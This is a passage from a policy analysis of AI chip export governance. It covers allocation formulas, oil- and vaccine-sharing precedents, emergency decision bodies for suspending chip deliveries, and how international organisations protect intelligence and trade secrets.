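If few chips go missing during the year, Malaysia will say that the listing is unnecessary, and Washington will say that it is working. The simplest test is to let the listing lapse and keep counting missing chips, which is cheaper for suppliers if a notice can restore the listing within 30 days. Keeping the listing also has an economic cost. *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, in The Straits Times, reports an estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that the new rules could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027, in a worst case with six months of disruption to data centres.

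## Sharing out chips when supply is short or capped

Even if Malaysia got off the American list, other customers might already have ordered most of Nvidia's output for the coming year. Licences and country lists determine whether a buyer may have controlled chips, while allocation determines how many each buyer gets and who gets them first. A company with a licence may wait a year for delivery, and a large quota does not help a country whose companies cannot get licences.

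Giving importing states a say is in one respect easier for allocation than for export permission. Suppliers decide on permission buyer by buyer, often on secret evidence, but an allocation formula can use public figures and apply to everyone at once. Importing states could negotiate the formula once, without needing a vote on each shipment.

### The limits Washington has set

In the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, BIS gave every middle-tier country the same quota of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, regardless of population. That was one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 120 in Singapore. A government could double its quota by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Orders of up to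 about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota.

A company from a middle-tier country that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years, more than six times its country's quota of 50,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these purchases would not count against the quota. Malaysia's total would therefore have depended less on its quota than on which companies Washington approved.

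The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also chose the 50 per cent limit on sales to China in January 2026, but the number of chips it allows depends on American purchases. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) measures American volume as the total processing power of a given chip model shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale. Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) puts the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, which implies American purchases of about 1.8 million. The ceiling will stop rising when Americans move on to newer models.

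The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips. This protects only orders for chips to be used in the United States, so if a Thai company and a Chinese company both had licences, Nvidia could serve the Chinese one first.

A ceiling does not guarantee anyone chips either. Khawam reports that Beijing told Chinese technology companies to pause their H200 orders after Washington first allowed the sales. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

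Members of Congress have tried to pass a law giving American buyers priority. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have made exporters to countries of concern certify that American buyers came first. The Senate version would have given American buyers a right of first refusal, with at least 15 business days of public notice, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*. The Senate passed its version, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

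The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, is weaker on this point. Before approving a licence for China or another country of concern, BIS would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce Americans' supply of such chips or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory. The certification would not give any American company a right to a particular chip. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed. Like the January rule, the bill does not address the order in which other importing countries receive their chips.

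### How oil importers agreed to share

In November 1974, a year after Arab producers had cut oil supplies, sixteen importing countries signed the agreement behind the International Energy Agency (IEA). They promised to share oil in the next emergency. Sharing would start when the group's supplies fell, or seemed about to fall, by at least 7 per cent of its recent consumption. Each member would then cut its consumption by 7 per cent, or by 10 per cent if the shortfall reached 12. Members would cover the rest from reserves, which all of them had to hold. The agreement defined what each could claim:

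supply right = permitted consumption − the member's share of the reserve drawdown

Suppose the group normally uses 1,000 units of oil a day and its supplies fall to 900. A 7 per cent cut brings consumption down to 930, so members draw 30 units a day from their reserves. A country that normally uses 100 units may now use 93. If it accounts for 12 per cent of the required reserves, it must draw 3.6 units from its own reserves, which leaves a supply right of 89.4. If its production and imports come to only 80, the others owe it 9.4 units. If they come to 95, it must give up 5.6.

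The agreement made sharing the default. Once the agency's staff reported a shortfall, members had to start sharing within 15 days of the Governing Board's review unless the Board voted to stop it. Each member had three votes, and another 100 were divided according to oil consumption. Stopping the system originally required 60 per cent of all votes and three-quarters of the votes that members held equally. Any five of the sixteen members could therefore keep it running, and the United States could not stop it alone.

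A single country could also ask for oil if its own supplies fell by more than 7 per cent. Sweden did so in 1979, when its price controls had encouraged oil companies to sell elsewhere, but the agency did not start the sharing system. In later emergencies, members sold oil from their reserves at the same time instead. They did this in the 1991 Gulf War, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan war in 2011 and twice in 2022, without activating the sharing system. A joint sale lowers the price for every buyer and is simpler, because nobody has to work out who owes oil to whom.

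Chip importers could not easily copy either method. A stored chip loses much of its value within a few years, so a reserve would be expensive to maintain. A chip shortage is also harder to measure than an oil shortage. The IEA could compare supplies with last year's consumption because oil use changes slowly, but demand for AI chips has been growing so fast that deliveries could rise by half in a year and still leave most buyers short. Orders are a poor measure of demand because buyers who expect rationing order more than they need.

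### COVAX and the order of the queue

COVAX was the international scheme for buying and sharing Covid-19 vaccines. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, ran it from 2020 with the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research. Donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer economies, while richer participants paid for their own.

Under its formula, participants would first receive doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 per cent of its people, roughly the share who were health workers, old or otherwise at high risk. After that, countries facing a greater threat would get more. The WHO's vaccine advisers recommended whom to vaccinate first. Staff from the WHO and Gavi calculated each country's share, and an independent group of experts checked the result. Governments had no vote on individual shipments because they had accepted the formula on joining.

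The formula could divide only the doses COVAX had, and rich governments had already ordered most of the early supply. By mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries with about 14 per cent of the world's population. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them. It had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023, but by then most countries had more vaccines than they needed.

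India's export restrictions caused much of COVAX's supply shortfall. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India for most of its early doses, but India held back exports from March 2021 during its own outbreak, and supplies to COVAX resumed only that November. A chip pool would face the same risk under any rule that put the supplying country's own customers first.

The formula itself was also flawed because it ignored doses from other sources. In early 2021 it gave Canada about 1.9 million doses, although Canada had reserved several doses per person directly from manufacturers. Later that year COVAX began to direct some supplies to the countries with the lowest vaccination rates. A chip formula could avoid this mistake by counting the chips a country already has, including those in servers that American cloud companies run there for local customers.

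### One million chips, four formulas

Suppose suppliers set aside a million H100-class chips for Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore. In that order, the countries have about 285, 215, 35 and 6 million people and economies of about $1,450, $2,250, $470 and $570 billion. The figures for past deliveries and data-centre power rest on assumptions. Deliveries from 2022 to 2024 are 5,000, 15,000, 45,000 and 60,000 chips, and data-centre power is 600, 1,000, 2,000 and 1,400 megawatts.

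| Chips received, by formula | Population | GDP | Past deliveries | Data-centre power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 527,000 | 306,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Brazil | 397,000 | 475,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Malaysia | 65,000 | 99,000 | 360,000 | 400,000 |
| Singapore | 11,000 | 120,000 | 480,000 | 280,000 |

Each state favours a different formula, so an open vote gives each formula one vote. In head-to-head votes, GDP beats population by three to one, with only Indonesia against, and power beats past deliveries by three to one, with only Singapore against. The vote between GDP and power is tied, with Indonesia and Brazil against Malaysia and Singapore. Averaging the GDP and power allocations gives Brazil about 338,000 chips, Malaysia 250,000, Indonesia 213,000 and Singapore 200,000. No state gets its first choice, but each gets more chips than it would under whichever of the two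 formulas it voted against.

Unlike with criteria for listing countries, each state can quickly tell whether it gains from a formula, because its finance ministry can calculate its share. Negotiators could create some uncertainty by fixing the formula several years before it applies, but states could still predict large differences, such as Indonesia having more people than Singapore.

The choice also depends on what sharing is for. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing the benefits of AI: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the sharing states' own foreign-policy interests. A pool meant to help poorer countries would give more weight to population. Self-determination is an argument for giving each country a minimum, as the 2025 quota did, because a laboratory needs a certain number of chips before it can train anything useful. A supplier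 pursuing its foreign policy would favour friendly countries rather than follow a formula.

Allocating chips by population can also give a country more than it can power. An H100 in a server uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Indonesia's 527,000 chips would therefore need about 790 megawatts, more than all the data-centre power assumed for the country. Owners are tempted to resell chips they cannot power, which can lead to diversion. The 527,000 chips would also cost about $13 billion, or 0.9 per cent of Indonesia's GDP, at the roughly $25,000 per chip implied by a CSIS estimate. Indonesia could instead lend part of its share to a data centre in Malaysia in return for computing time, although its researchers would then depend on Malaysia as well as on the supplier.

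The formula for sharing out chips also affects how governments and buyers behave. If shares depend on data centre power, governments gain by approving sites that may stay half empty. If they depend on past deliveries, buyers stock up in the years used to set shares, so negotiators should choose years that are already over. States would also have to bargain over which years to count. Adding 2025 and 2026, when Malaysia was building quickly, would probably put it ahead of Singapore. Shares based on past deliveries also carry forward the effects of old licence refusals, as votes based on installed compute would. The model treaty clause's ceiling, set at recent monthly averages, has the same fault, though it matters little over sixty days.

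### Companies own the chips

Governments do not own the chips they would be sharing out. Nvidia chooses its customers, sets its prices, and books production at TSMC long before it delivers. An agreement among states cannot by itself secure a million chips from a private company that has other orders to fill.

The United States can limit sales fairly easily. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters count their own shipments and submit the figures with their licence applications, and BIS says it will routinely check them. The same paperwork could support a ceiling for each importing country under an agreed formula. Counting shipments by destination is much simpler than verifying how Chinese customers use the chips, which researchers cited by Khawam doubt anyone can do.

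Guaranteeing a minimum supply is harder. A supplier government could adopt the right of first refusal proposed in the GAIN AI Act, requiring exporters to offer a share of their output to buyers in the agreed countries at the market price for 15 business days before selling it elsewhere. Companies would keep control of ownership and prices, and could put unclaimed chips back on sale. But the US government has little reason to give foreign buyers this right when Congress did not enact it for American buyers.

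The other way for importing states to secure a minimum is to order chips jointly a year or two ahead and divide the deliveries by their own formula. COVAX, which pooled vaccine purchases, showed that a joint buyer gets supplies only if it pays early enough to hold a place in the queue. The states would not need a vote in Washington, though each shipment would still need whatever licences the supplier required.

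The oil agreement also dealt with private ownership. Oil companies held most of the cargoes, so they were to reroute them voluntarily at first, and governments were ready to order them to if that failed. American companies needed protection from antitrust law before they could discuss supplies with one another. Chip companies would probably need similar protection before planning deliveries together.

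Companies already ration chips when demand exceeds supply. According to Eastland, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Without a public formula, a Thai buyer's access often depends on a seller's private judgement about which customers matter most.

In the country-listing case, an agreed share would be worth little if the supplier could withhold it by refusing licences. If BIS refused a licence to one Malaysian company, the chips should stay available to other qualified Malaysian buyers, so that the country could still get its full share. Supplier states could also cap a suspect country at its formula share during an investigation. This would limit diversion without requiring a licence for every order.

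The formula could also help with enforcement in the diversion case. Once the supplier had cut off the data centre, the centre's chips would count against the host country's share if foreign investigators had found the diversion, but not if the host had reported it first. Governments would then have a reason to look for smugglers, because a government that ignored them would risk losing part of its quota.

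## Small executive bodies for urgent decisions

A quota rule can reward a government for reporting smugglers, but someone still has to stop the deliveries quickly. The November rule's data-centre threshold applies at roughly 760 H100 chips. That many chips fill 95 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, or about 12 tonnes in total, and fit on one lorry. The supplier groups hold plenaries only about once a year, so the usual solution is to let a few states, or a single official, act for everyone else.

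### What research shows about speed

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* divides a response into recognising the crisis, deciding on measures and carrying them out. Voting rules mainly affect the decision stage. In the diversion case, a supplier's intelligence service recognises the problem, and exporters and customs officers carry out the cut-off.

The best measurements of the second stage come from the European Union and its predecessor. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) covers 1,262 proposals for directives, the laws that member states then write into their own legislation. Some proposals needed unanimity, and others needed a qualified majority of about five-sevenths of the weighted votes. Between 1974 and 1979 the majority-vote proposals took 74 per cent less time on average. Part of the gap may exist because those proposals covered easier subjects,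 since Golub did not grade proposals by importance.

The advantage then shrank to 13 per cent. Golub attributes this to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and fought the other governments over the budget. But his measure covers every proposal from 1979 onwards, so it cannot separate her influence from that of anything else that began that year.

Adding a second decision-maker slowed European lawmaking far more than adding member states did. Proposals took 147 per cent longer when the European Parliament could propose amendments that governments could not easily overturn, and 174 per cent longer when it could also reject a law outright. The entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal had no measurable effect, which Golub suggests was partly because newcomers had to accept existing laws before joining.

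Later studies mostly support these results. Golub's *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007) found serious flaws in four earlier studies that used similar statistics. His corrected analysis showed that majority voting and enlargement had sped up the most important laws, while Parliament's new powers and extreme disagreement among governments had slowed them. König (2007) studied proposals from 1984 to 1999 and also found that majority voting sped up decisions, though he found that Parliament delayed them only modestly. Häge (2012) compared decisions before and after the Lisbon Treaty changed the rules, and his results agree with the earlier work on Parliament.

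Heidi Hardt's book *Time to React* compares 61 peace operations that four regional organisations launched between 1991 and 2009. According to a review in The Global Observatory, the African Union took an average of 3.8 months to start an operation after it was requested, and the much richer EU took six. Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors and concluded that personal ties explained much of the difference, because African Union ambassadors settled disagreements in corridors and over dinner. The reviewer objects that she did not allow for the size of the operations, and governments may well agree faster on sending a few advisers than on sending an armed force.

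These findings carry over better to control lists than to the diversion case. In the fastest year that Golub measured, the median directive took 236 days, and nobody in these studies had to decide within hours on secret intelligence. The findings still suggest that in a chip regime, any second opinion should come after an emergency decision, and that the size of the deciding body matters less than whether its members want the same thing. Importing states that fear being listed may want something quite different from what suppliers want.

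### Four forms of delegation

A large membership can hand over urgent decisions in four ways, which differ in what happens if the overseeing body does nothing.

| Form | How it works | If the body does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act first, confirm later | One state or official acts, and a body must approve by a deadline | The measure ends | US War Powers Resolution |
| Act unless stopped | The measure goes ahead unless a body votes against it in time | The measure goes ahead | Challenge inspections for chemical weapons |
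| Standing committee | A few members, some in rotating seats, decide for everyone | Nothing happens | UN Security Council |
| Full discretion | One government or official decides alone | The measure stands | A written notice from BIS to a company |

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end military action after 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". If suspensions of chip deliveries had a similar deadline, a supplier could avoid it by describing a suspension as a delay in processing licences.

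### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party that suspects a violation can demand that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 elected members and holds three regular meetings a year, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. But under the OPCW's rules of procedure, the Council must convene immediately when an inspection request arrives, and members should be ready to attend at short notice.

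The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so 11 members can prevent this by voting for the inspection, abstaining or staying away. If the accusing and accused states both sit on the Council, they are excluded from the vote, and nine of the other 39 members are enough.

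The default makes a large difference. If each of the 41 members independently had a 60 per cent chance of opposing an inspection, it would still go ahead about 97 times in 100, compared with about 10 times in 100 if it needed a majority in favour. A fairly large council can therefore oversee an urgent decision, as long as the decision does not wait for its approval.

The later steps are slower. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but it can take up to 108 hours to let them inside, so entry can come about five days after notice. The state can also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see.

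No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. Several explanations are plausible, and nobody can test them properly:

- Accusers may have to reveal how they learned of the site, and a government that cleans up in five days can then claim that the inspectors cleared it.
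- A request is a public accusation, and the accused may answer with one of its own. If the Council finds that a request was abusive, it can also consider charging the accuser for the inspection.
- States have quieter options, such as asking for clarification. The OPCW can also investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons, and International Peace Institute (2017) reports that its teams can deploy in under 24 hours and that the Director-General can start some of these investigations.
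- Each year without a request makes the first one look more drastic.

Supporters can reply that the threat of a challenge inspection is enough to deter violations. But governments have chosen not to request one even when they were ready to use force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018. The coalition instead bombed Syrian sites a week after the chemical attack in Douma.

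A chip supplier would have less reason to hold back from using an emergency power, because it can stop its own shipments without getting permission to enter a building or publicly naming the operator. The main danger for importing states is therefore that suppliers would use the power too often.

### The Security Council's permanent seats

The UN Security Council is the best-known small body with power to act for a large membership. The General Assembly elects ten of its 15 members for two-year terms. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France hold the other five seats permanently, and each can veto any substantive decision.

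Binder, who studies how conflicts reach the UN Security Council's agenda, notes that the Council met on Libya in 2011 six days after the uprising there turned into armed conflict. The civil war in Uganda reached the agenda only in 2006, more than ten years after it began. These cases show that a small body can take up some crises quickly and others slowly, though they do not prove that vetoes caused the delay.

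The UN Security Council's permanent seats reflect the outcome of the Second World War. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added four elected seats, but the permanent ones have stayed the same, except that a different government now represents China and Russia has taken over the Soviet seat. Changing them requires the approval of two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent ones. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for two decades without success.

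A permanent seat on a chip regime's executive body for the leading chip designer or the largest data-centre host of 2026 might make little sense by 2036. If the founders insist on reserved seats, the seats should lapse after perhaps six years unless the members renew them.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the smallest council of all in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation and require AI chips, except those in small groups, to operate in monitored facilities. They acknowledge that governments still lack the political will to adopt it.

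The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the director-general of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors their use. All its active decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues favour a small Council because no agreement would work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and because requiring fewer states to approve changes would make the agreement quicker to adapt. By the earlier formula, two members that each object to 2 per cent of proposals would block 4 per cent of them, compared with 55 per cent for a body of 40. As rivals, the United States and China would probably each object to far more than 2 per cent.

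The draft leaves room for more members but sets no criteria for choosing them. Since changes to the governing structure need the Council's consensus, either founder could keep another state out. The Council may invite selected parties to join its debates and show them sensitive information, but they could not vote. Any party may recommend amendments, but the Council is "not obligated to adopt" them. Every party may attend a review conference every three years.

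Importing states would have little choice about joining, because under the draft treaty parties could keep monitored chips but non-parties would have no access to them. A party that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips. Malaysia would depend on the treaty for its data centres even more than it does on BIS today, and would still have no vote.

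Two of the draft's procedures bear directly on emergencies:

- The director-general may change certain limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The changes last 30 days and then lapse unless the Council approves them. This is a clear case of acting first and confirming later, although the general veto leaves it uncertain whether a member could end a change sooner.
- Any party may request a challenge inspection, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. In the meantime, officials of another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. But approval needs consensus, the reverse of the chemical weapons rule. Washington or Beijing could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, because the inspection article does not exclude a Council member from its own case.

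### An emergency procedure for chips

A chip regime could combine the draft's temporary measures and exit searches with a committee in which importers have real influence. The procedure would apply only to named operators. Listing a country is less urgent, so the committee should have no power to do it.

1. The supplier suspends deliveries to the operator at once. It tells the other suppliers, which hold their own deliveries, and one designated official in the host state.
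2. Within 24 hours, the host's police or customs officers begin checking vehicles that leave the site. Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with delivery records.
3. Within seven days, a committee of seven states votes on whether the suspension should continue. If it does not confirm the suspension by then, deliveries resume.
4. Within thirty days, the review panel rules on the evidence.
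5. Once a year, the full board examines all the suspensions together.

The second step is essential because stopping deliveries does nothing about chips already delivered. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chips that report their own location could make the check faster, but they would need better protection against tampering. Neither method catches an operator that rents computing time to a barred user, since the chips never move. Inspectors would need the operator's customer records to detect that.

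The committee would have three supplier seats and four rotating importer seats. Confirming a suspension would need four votes, including at least two from importers. The supplier that ordered the suspension and the host state would give up their seats to alternates for that case, though the host could speak. How much of the intelligence members may see is a separate problem.

If all three suppliers vote yes and each of the four importers independently has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the committee confirms the suspension 92 per cent of the time. Requiring all four importers to agree would cut that to 24 per cent. Requiring only one would raise it to 99 per cent but make side deals easy.

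Hardt's findings favour terms long enough for members to get to know one another. If the four importer seats have two-year terms and two of them change hands each year, two experienced members always remain. But with 32 importers sharing those seats, each would serve once every 16 years on average, and most would have to rely on the yearly review.

The committee would ask only whether the supplier has specific evidence against the operator, and the review panel would test that evidence more thoroughly. *Time frames*, a study of rapid-response mechanisms at international organisations, argues that expertise produced to meet urgent demands differs in substance from other expertise. That is a good reason to treat the committee's one-week conclusions as provisional.

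Suppliers would want something in return, since BIS can already cut off a buyer by written notice without anyone's approval. A confirmed suspension would oblige every other supplier to stop selling to the operator. It would also oblige the host to keep watching the site, which Washington cannot order.

### Testing the procedure for abuse

A supplier could suspend deliveries to the same operator again each time a suspension lapsed, so the rules should require evidence that the committee has not already seen. A supplier could also hold up an operator's licences without announcing a suspension, much as the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its military operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. The rules should therefore treat any halt of more than seven days in licensed deliveries to one buyer as a suspension, unless the seller can show a commercial reason.

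Repeated suspensions against different operators in one country are harder to judge. If BIS suspended six Malaysian data centres in two years and none in Thailand, it might be putting pressure on Malaysia over tariffs, or smugglers might prefer Malaysian ports. The number of suspensions cannot show which, but the review panel's findings can help. If a supplier's evidence is sound four times in five, there is a less than 2 per cent chance that the panel would reject four or more of six suspensions.

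The founding text could penalize a supplier whose suspensions are often rejected. If the panel had rejected more than half of at least six suspensions against one country's operators, then for the next twelve months the supplier would need the committee's approval before suspending another operator there. It would lose the speed that justified the emergency power. However, six cases might take years to accumulate, and investors could have left by then.

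A second limit would address suspensions that amount to listing a whole country. If a supplier suspended three or more operators that together received over a quarter of a country's chips in the past year, it would have to open the ordinary listing procedure, giving reasons and allowing sixty days for a reply. Individual suspensions could continue in the meantime, so the rule would not help smuggling networks.

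Importers could also abuse the procedure by voting against every suspension out of solidarity. If each importer had a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, the committee would confirm about 35 per cent of suspensions even if every supplier voted in favour, and the suppliers would soon return to acting alone. Publishing each member's vote a year later, beside the panel's ruling on the same case, would reveal such voting. It would also expose importers that had voted against an influential supplier, so some might prefer secret votes.

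## Protecting technical and intelligence information

Importing states on the emergency committee would have a week to decide whether a supplier's evidence justified cutting off a data centre, so they would have to see some of what the supplier knows. A leak could warn the operator or expose an informant, but every protection against leaks would give the states voting less information.

### Four kinds of secret

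Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* studies how international organisations handle confidential material. It calls private information sensitive if spreading it widely would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever disclosed it. Four kinds of sensitive information matter for chips.

| Information | What a leak would do | How long it stays sensitive | Where a voting member needs it |
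|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs and manufacturing know-how | Help a competitor copy the chip or the process | Several years | Nowhere |
| Firms' order books | Tell rivals and traders who is buying, and at what price | About a year | Allocation, but only as totals for each country |
| Methods of detecting smuggling | Let smugglers avoid them | Years | Country listings and disputed licences, to judge how reliable the evidence is |
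| The identity of a target | Warn the operator | Days, until the supplier acts | Emergency cut-offs, after deliveries have stopped |

A member voting on a control list needs to know a chip's performance, which its maker publishes, and roughly how close other countries are to matching that performance. It does not need the circuit layout, so an importing state could vote on every kind of chip decision without seeing a design.

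Order books are almost as easy to protect, because an allocation formula uses national totals. In a country with one large buyer, though, anyone could infer that buyer's orders from the total. To prevent this, statistical offices withhold figures that cover only one or two firms, and a chip regime could do the same.

Companies' data can complicate disputes, however. After Brazil complained in 1998 that Canada was subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada withheld much of the information that might have cleared it, according to Carnegie and Carson. WTO judges later held that a panel may draw unfavourable conclusions from such a refusal. A panel hearing chip disputes would need the same power over suppliers.

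### How the IAEA handles its members' secrets

Most of what IAEA inspectors learn stays with the agency's staff, known as the secretariat. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), which reproduces a letter of complaint from Iran, sets out the rules. Iran's inspection agreement forbids the agency from passing what it learns to any other state. The secretariat may give the Board of Governors specific information, but "only to the extent necessary" for the agency's work. Iran can also ask inspectors to read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. The Board endorsed stricter confidentiality rules in 1997, as it widened inspectors' access.

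The reports that the secretariat sends to member governments are much less secure. Iran complained in 2005 that Western media always published the reports about it before the Board met, and in 2021 that more than 1,000 people could open them on the agency's document site, including some who had left their countries' missions. Iran had an interest in complaining, because the reports described its violations and it wanted the agency to leave out the detailed results. But outsiders can easily confirm that restricted papers leak. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), dated 6 May 2015 and marked "For official use only", had reached a public blog on arms control law by July. The same blog had obtained another restricted Board paper, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development* (2014), the previous September. Both were general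 reviews, so their release probably did little harm.

#### The North Korean images

The best evidence that a mixed board can use intelligence comes from the IAEA's dealings with North Korea in 1993. North Korea had told the agency that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's laboratory analysis pointed to several operations. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that they were of a type normally used to store nuclear waste and that North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. Waste samples could have shown how much plutonium the country really had, but it refused to let inspectors in.

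The agency showed the images to the Board in a closed session in February 1993. Within days the Board endorsed the demand for an inspection, and on 1 April it voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in breach. Fischer credits the images with convincing the Board and calls them a useful precedent. At least one member, Brazil, had objected to the inspection earlier that February, according to a press digest by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California.

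The Board still depended on Washington's choices. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), an article by a retired CIA analyst, US intelligence was the only source of information on the programme before inspectors first visited the site in 1992. In a talk published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, a former practitioner recalls that intelligence agencies kept control of the first satellite images the IAEA used.

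Some open evidence supported the same conclusion. Researchers at King's College London bought commercial images of the same nuclear complex for £1,500 each, and Doyle reported that comparing images from 1986 and 1990 revealed large-scale construction at a suspected plutonium plant. A supplier that can make its case from shipping records, resale advertisements or commercial images does not have to disclose secret information.

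### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, with sections on handling information, staff conduct, inspections and breaches. The convention's parties see more of each other's data than IAEA members do, since each is entitled to the others' declarations. The state that supplies a document chooses one of three levels of protection for it. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and where possible they store data in a form that does not identify the plant.

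If a state suspects a leak, the OPCW's Director-General investigates and can punish staff. A confidentiality commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions, handles disputes between a state and the organisation. It has apparently never had a dispute to settle, perhaps because few secrets have leaked or because the victims did not notice. Iran has asked the IAEA for a similar body. The annex also frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret would get no compensation from it. Nvidia and ASML would probably insist on compensation before sharing confidential information with a chip regime.

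### Theft and evasion among suppliers

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to jointly develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, in a consortium now called Urenco. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner. Two years later the firm had him translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, and he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant. He went home at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of parts makers. His work helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

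The theft exposed German designs through a Dutch subcontractor, so each partner's secrets were only as safe as the least careful firm that handled them. Carnegie and Carson recount that by 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was hiding a weapons programme. Officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but they kept the information to themselves.

In 1987 it became public that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines for milling quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the controllers. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the Cold War export committee to which both Japan and Norway belonged. The sellers had described the machines in their licence applications as simpler models. CoCom learned of the sale from an employee of a trading company involved in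 it, and Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The case shows how little a member government may know about its own exporters, although no CoCom secret leaked.

Chip secrets have also leaked from inside supplier states. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets from TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. One was a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the local arm of a Japanese equipment maker.

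### Whether importing states leak more

None of these cases shows that importing states are the greater risk, though there is evidence against them. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had obtained and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' digest records a suspicion in 1993 that Brazil had given Iraq a centrifuge design. But the proven source of Iraq's centrifuge drawings was a group of German engineers, some of whom had worked for a company in the Urenco programme.

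The record cannot show that importing states are safer either. Suppliers held nearly all the secrets, so they had nearly all the opportunities to leak them. A fair comparison would divide the number of leaks by the number of secrets held, but governments conceal both numbers. Known leaks are also skewed toward those that reached newspapers, because an official's private warning to a friend may never be discovered.

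A short record without leaks would be weak evidence that importing governments can keep files secret. If they handled 20 secret files without a leak, even a 14 per cent chance of a leak per file would remain possible. At that rate, all 20 files would stay secret about one time in 20.

The more governments know a secret, the more likely it is to leak, whoever they are. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 3 per cent for three governments, 12 per cent for 13, and 33 per cent for the imagined body of 40. This is a good reason to share secrets with few governments, but it doesn't justify sharing them only with suppliers. It would be better to choose governments that have a stake in the case, as the host and the accusing supplier both do.

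### What each protection costs in voice

#### Limiting who reads the evidence

The IAEA usually lets only its secretariat see the raw data, so members vote on conclusions they cannot check. FDD (2017), which wants tougher inspections, complained that the agency's annual report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their goals in each country, which made its conclusions hard to assess. A chip secretariat would have the further weakness of starting with no intelligence of its own.

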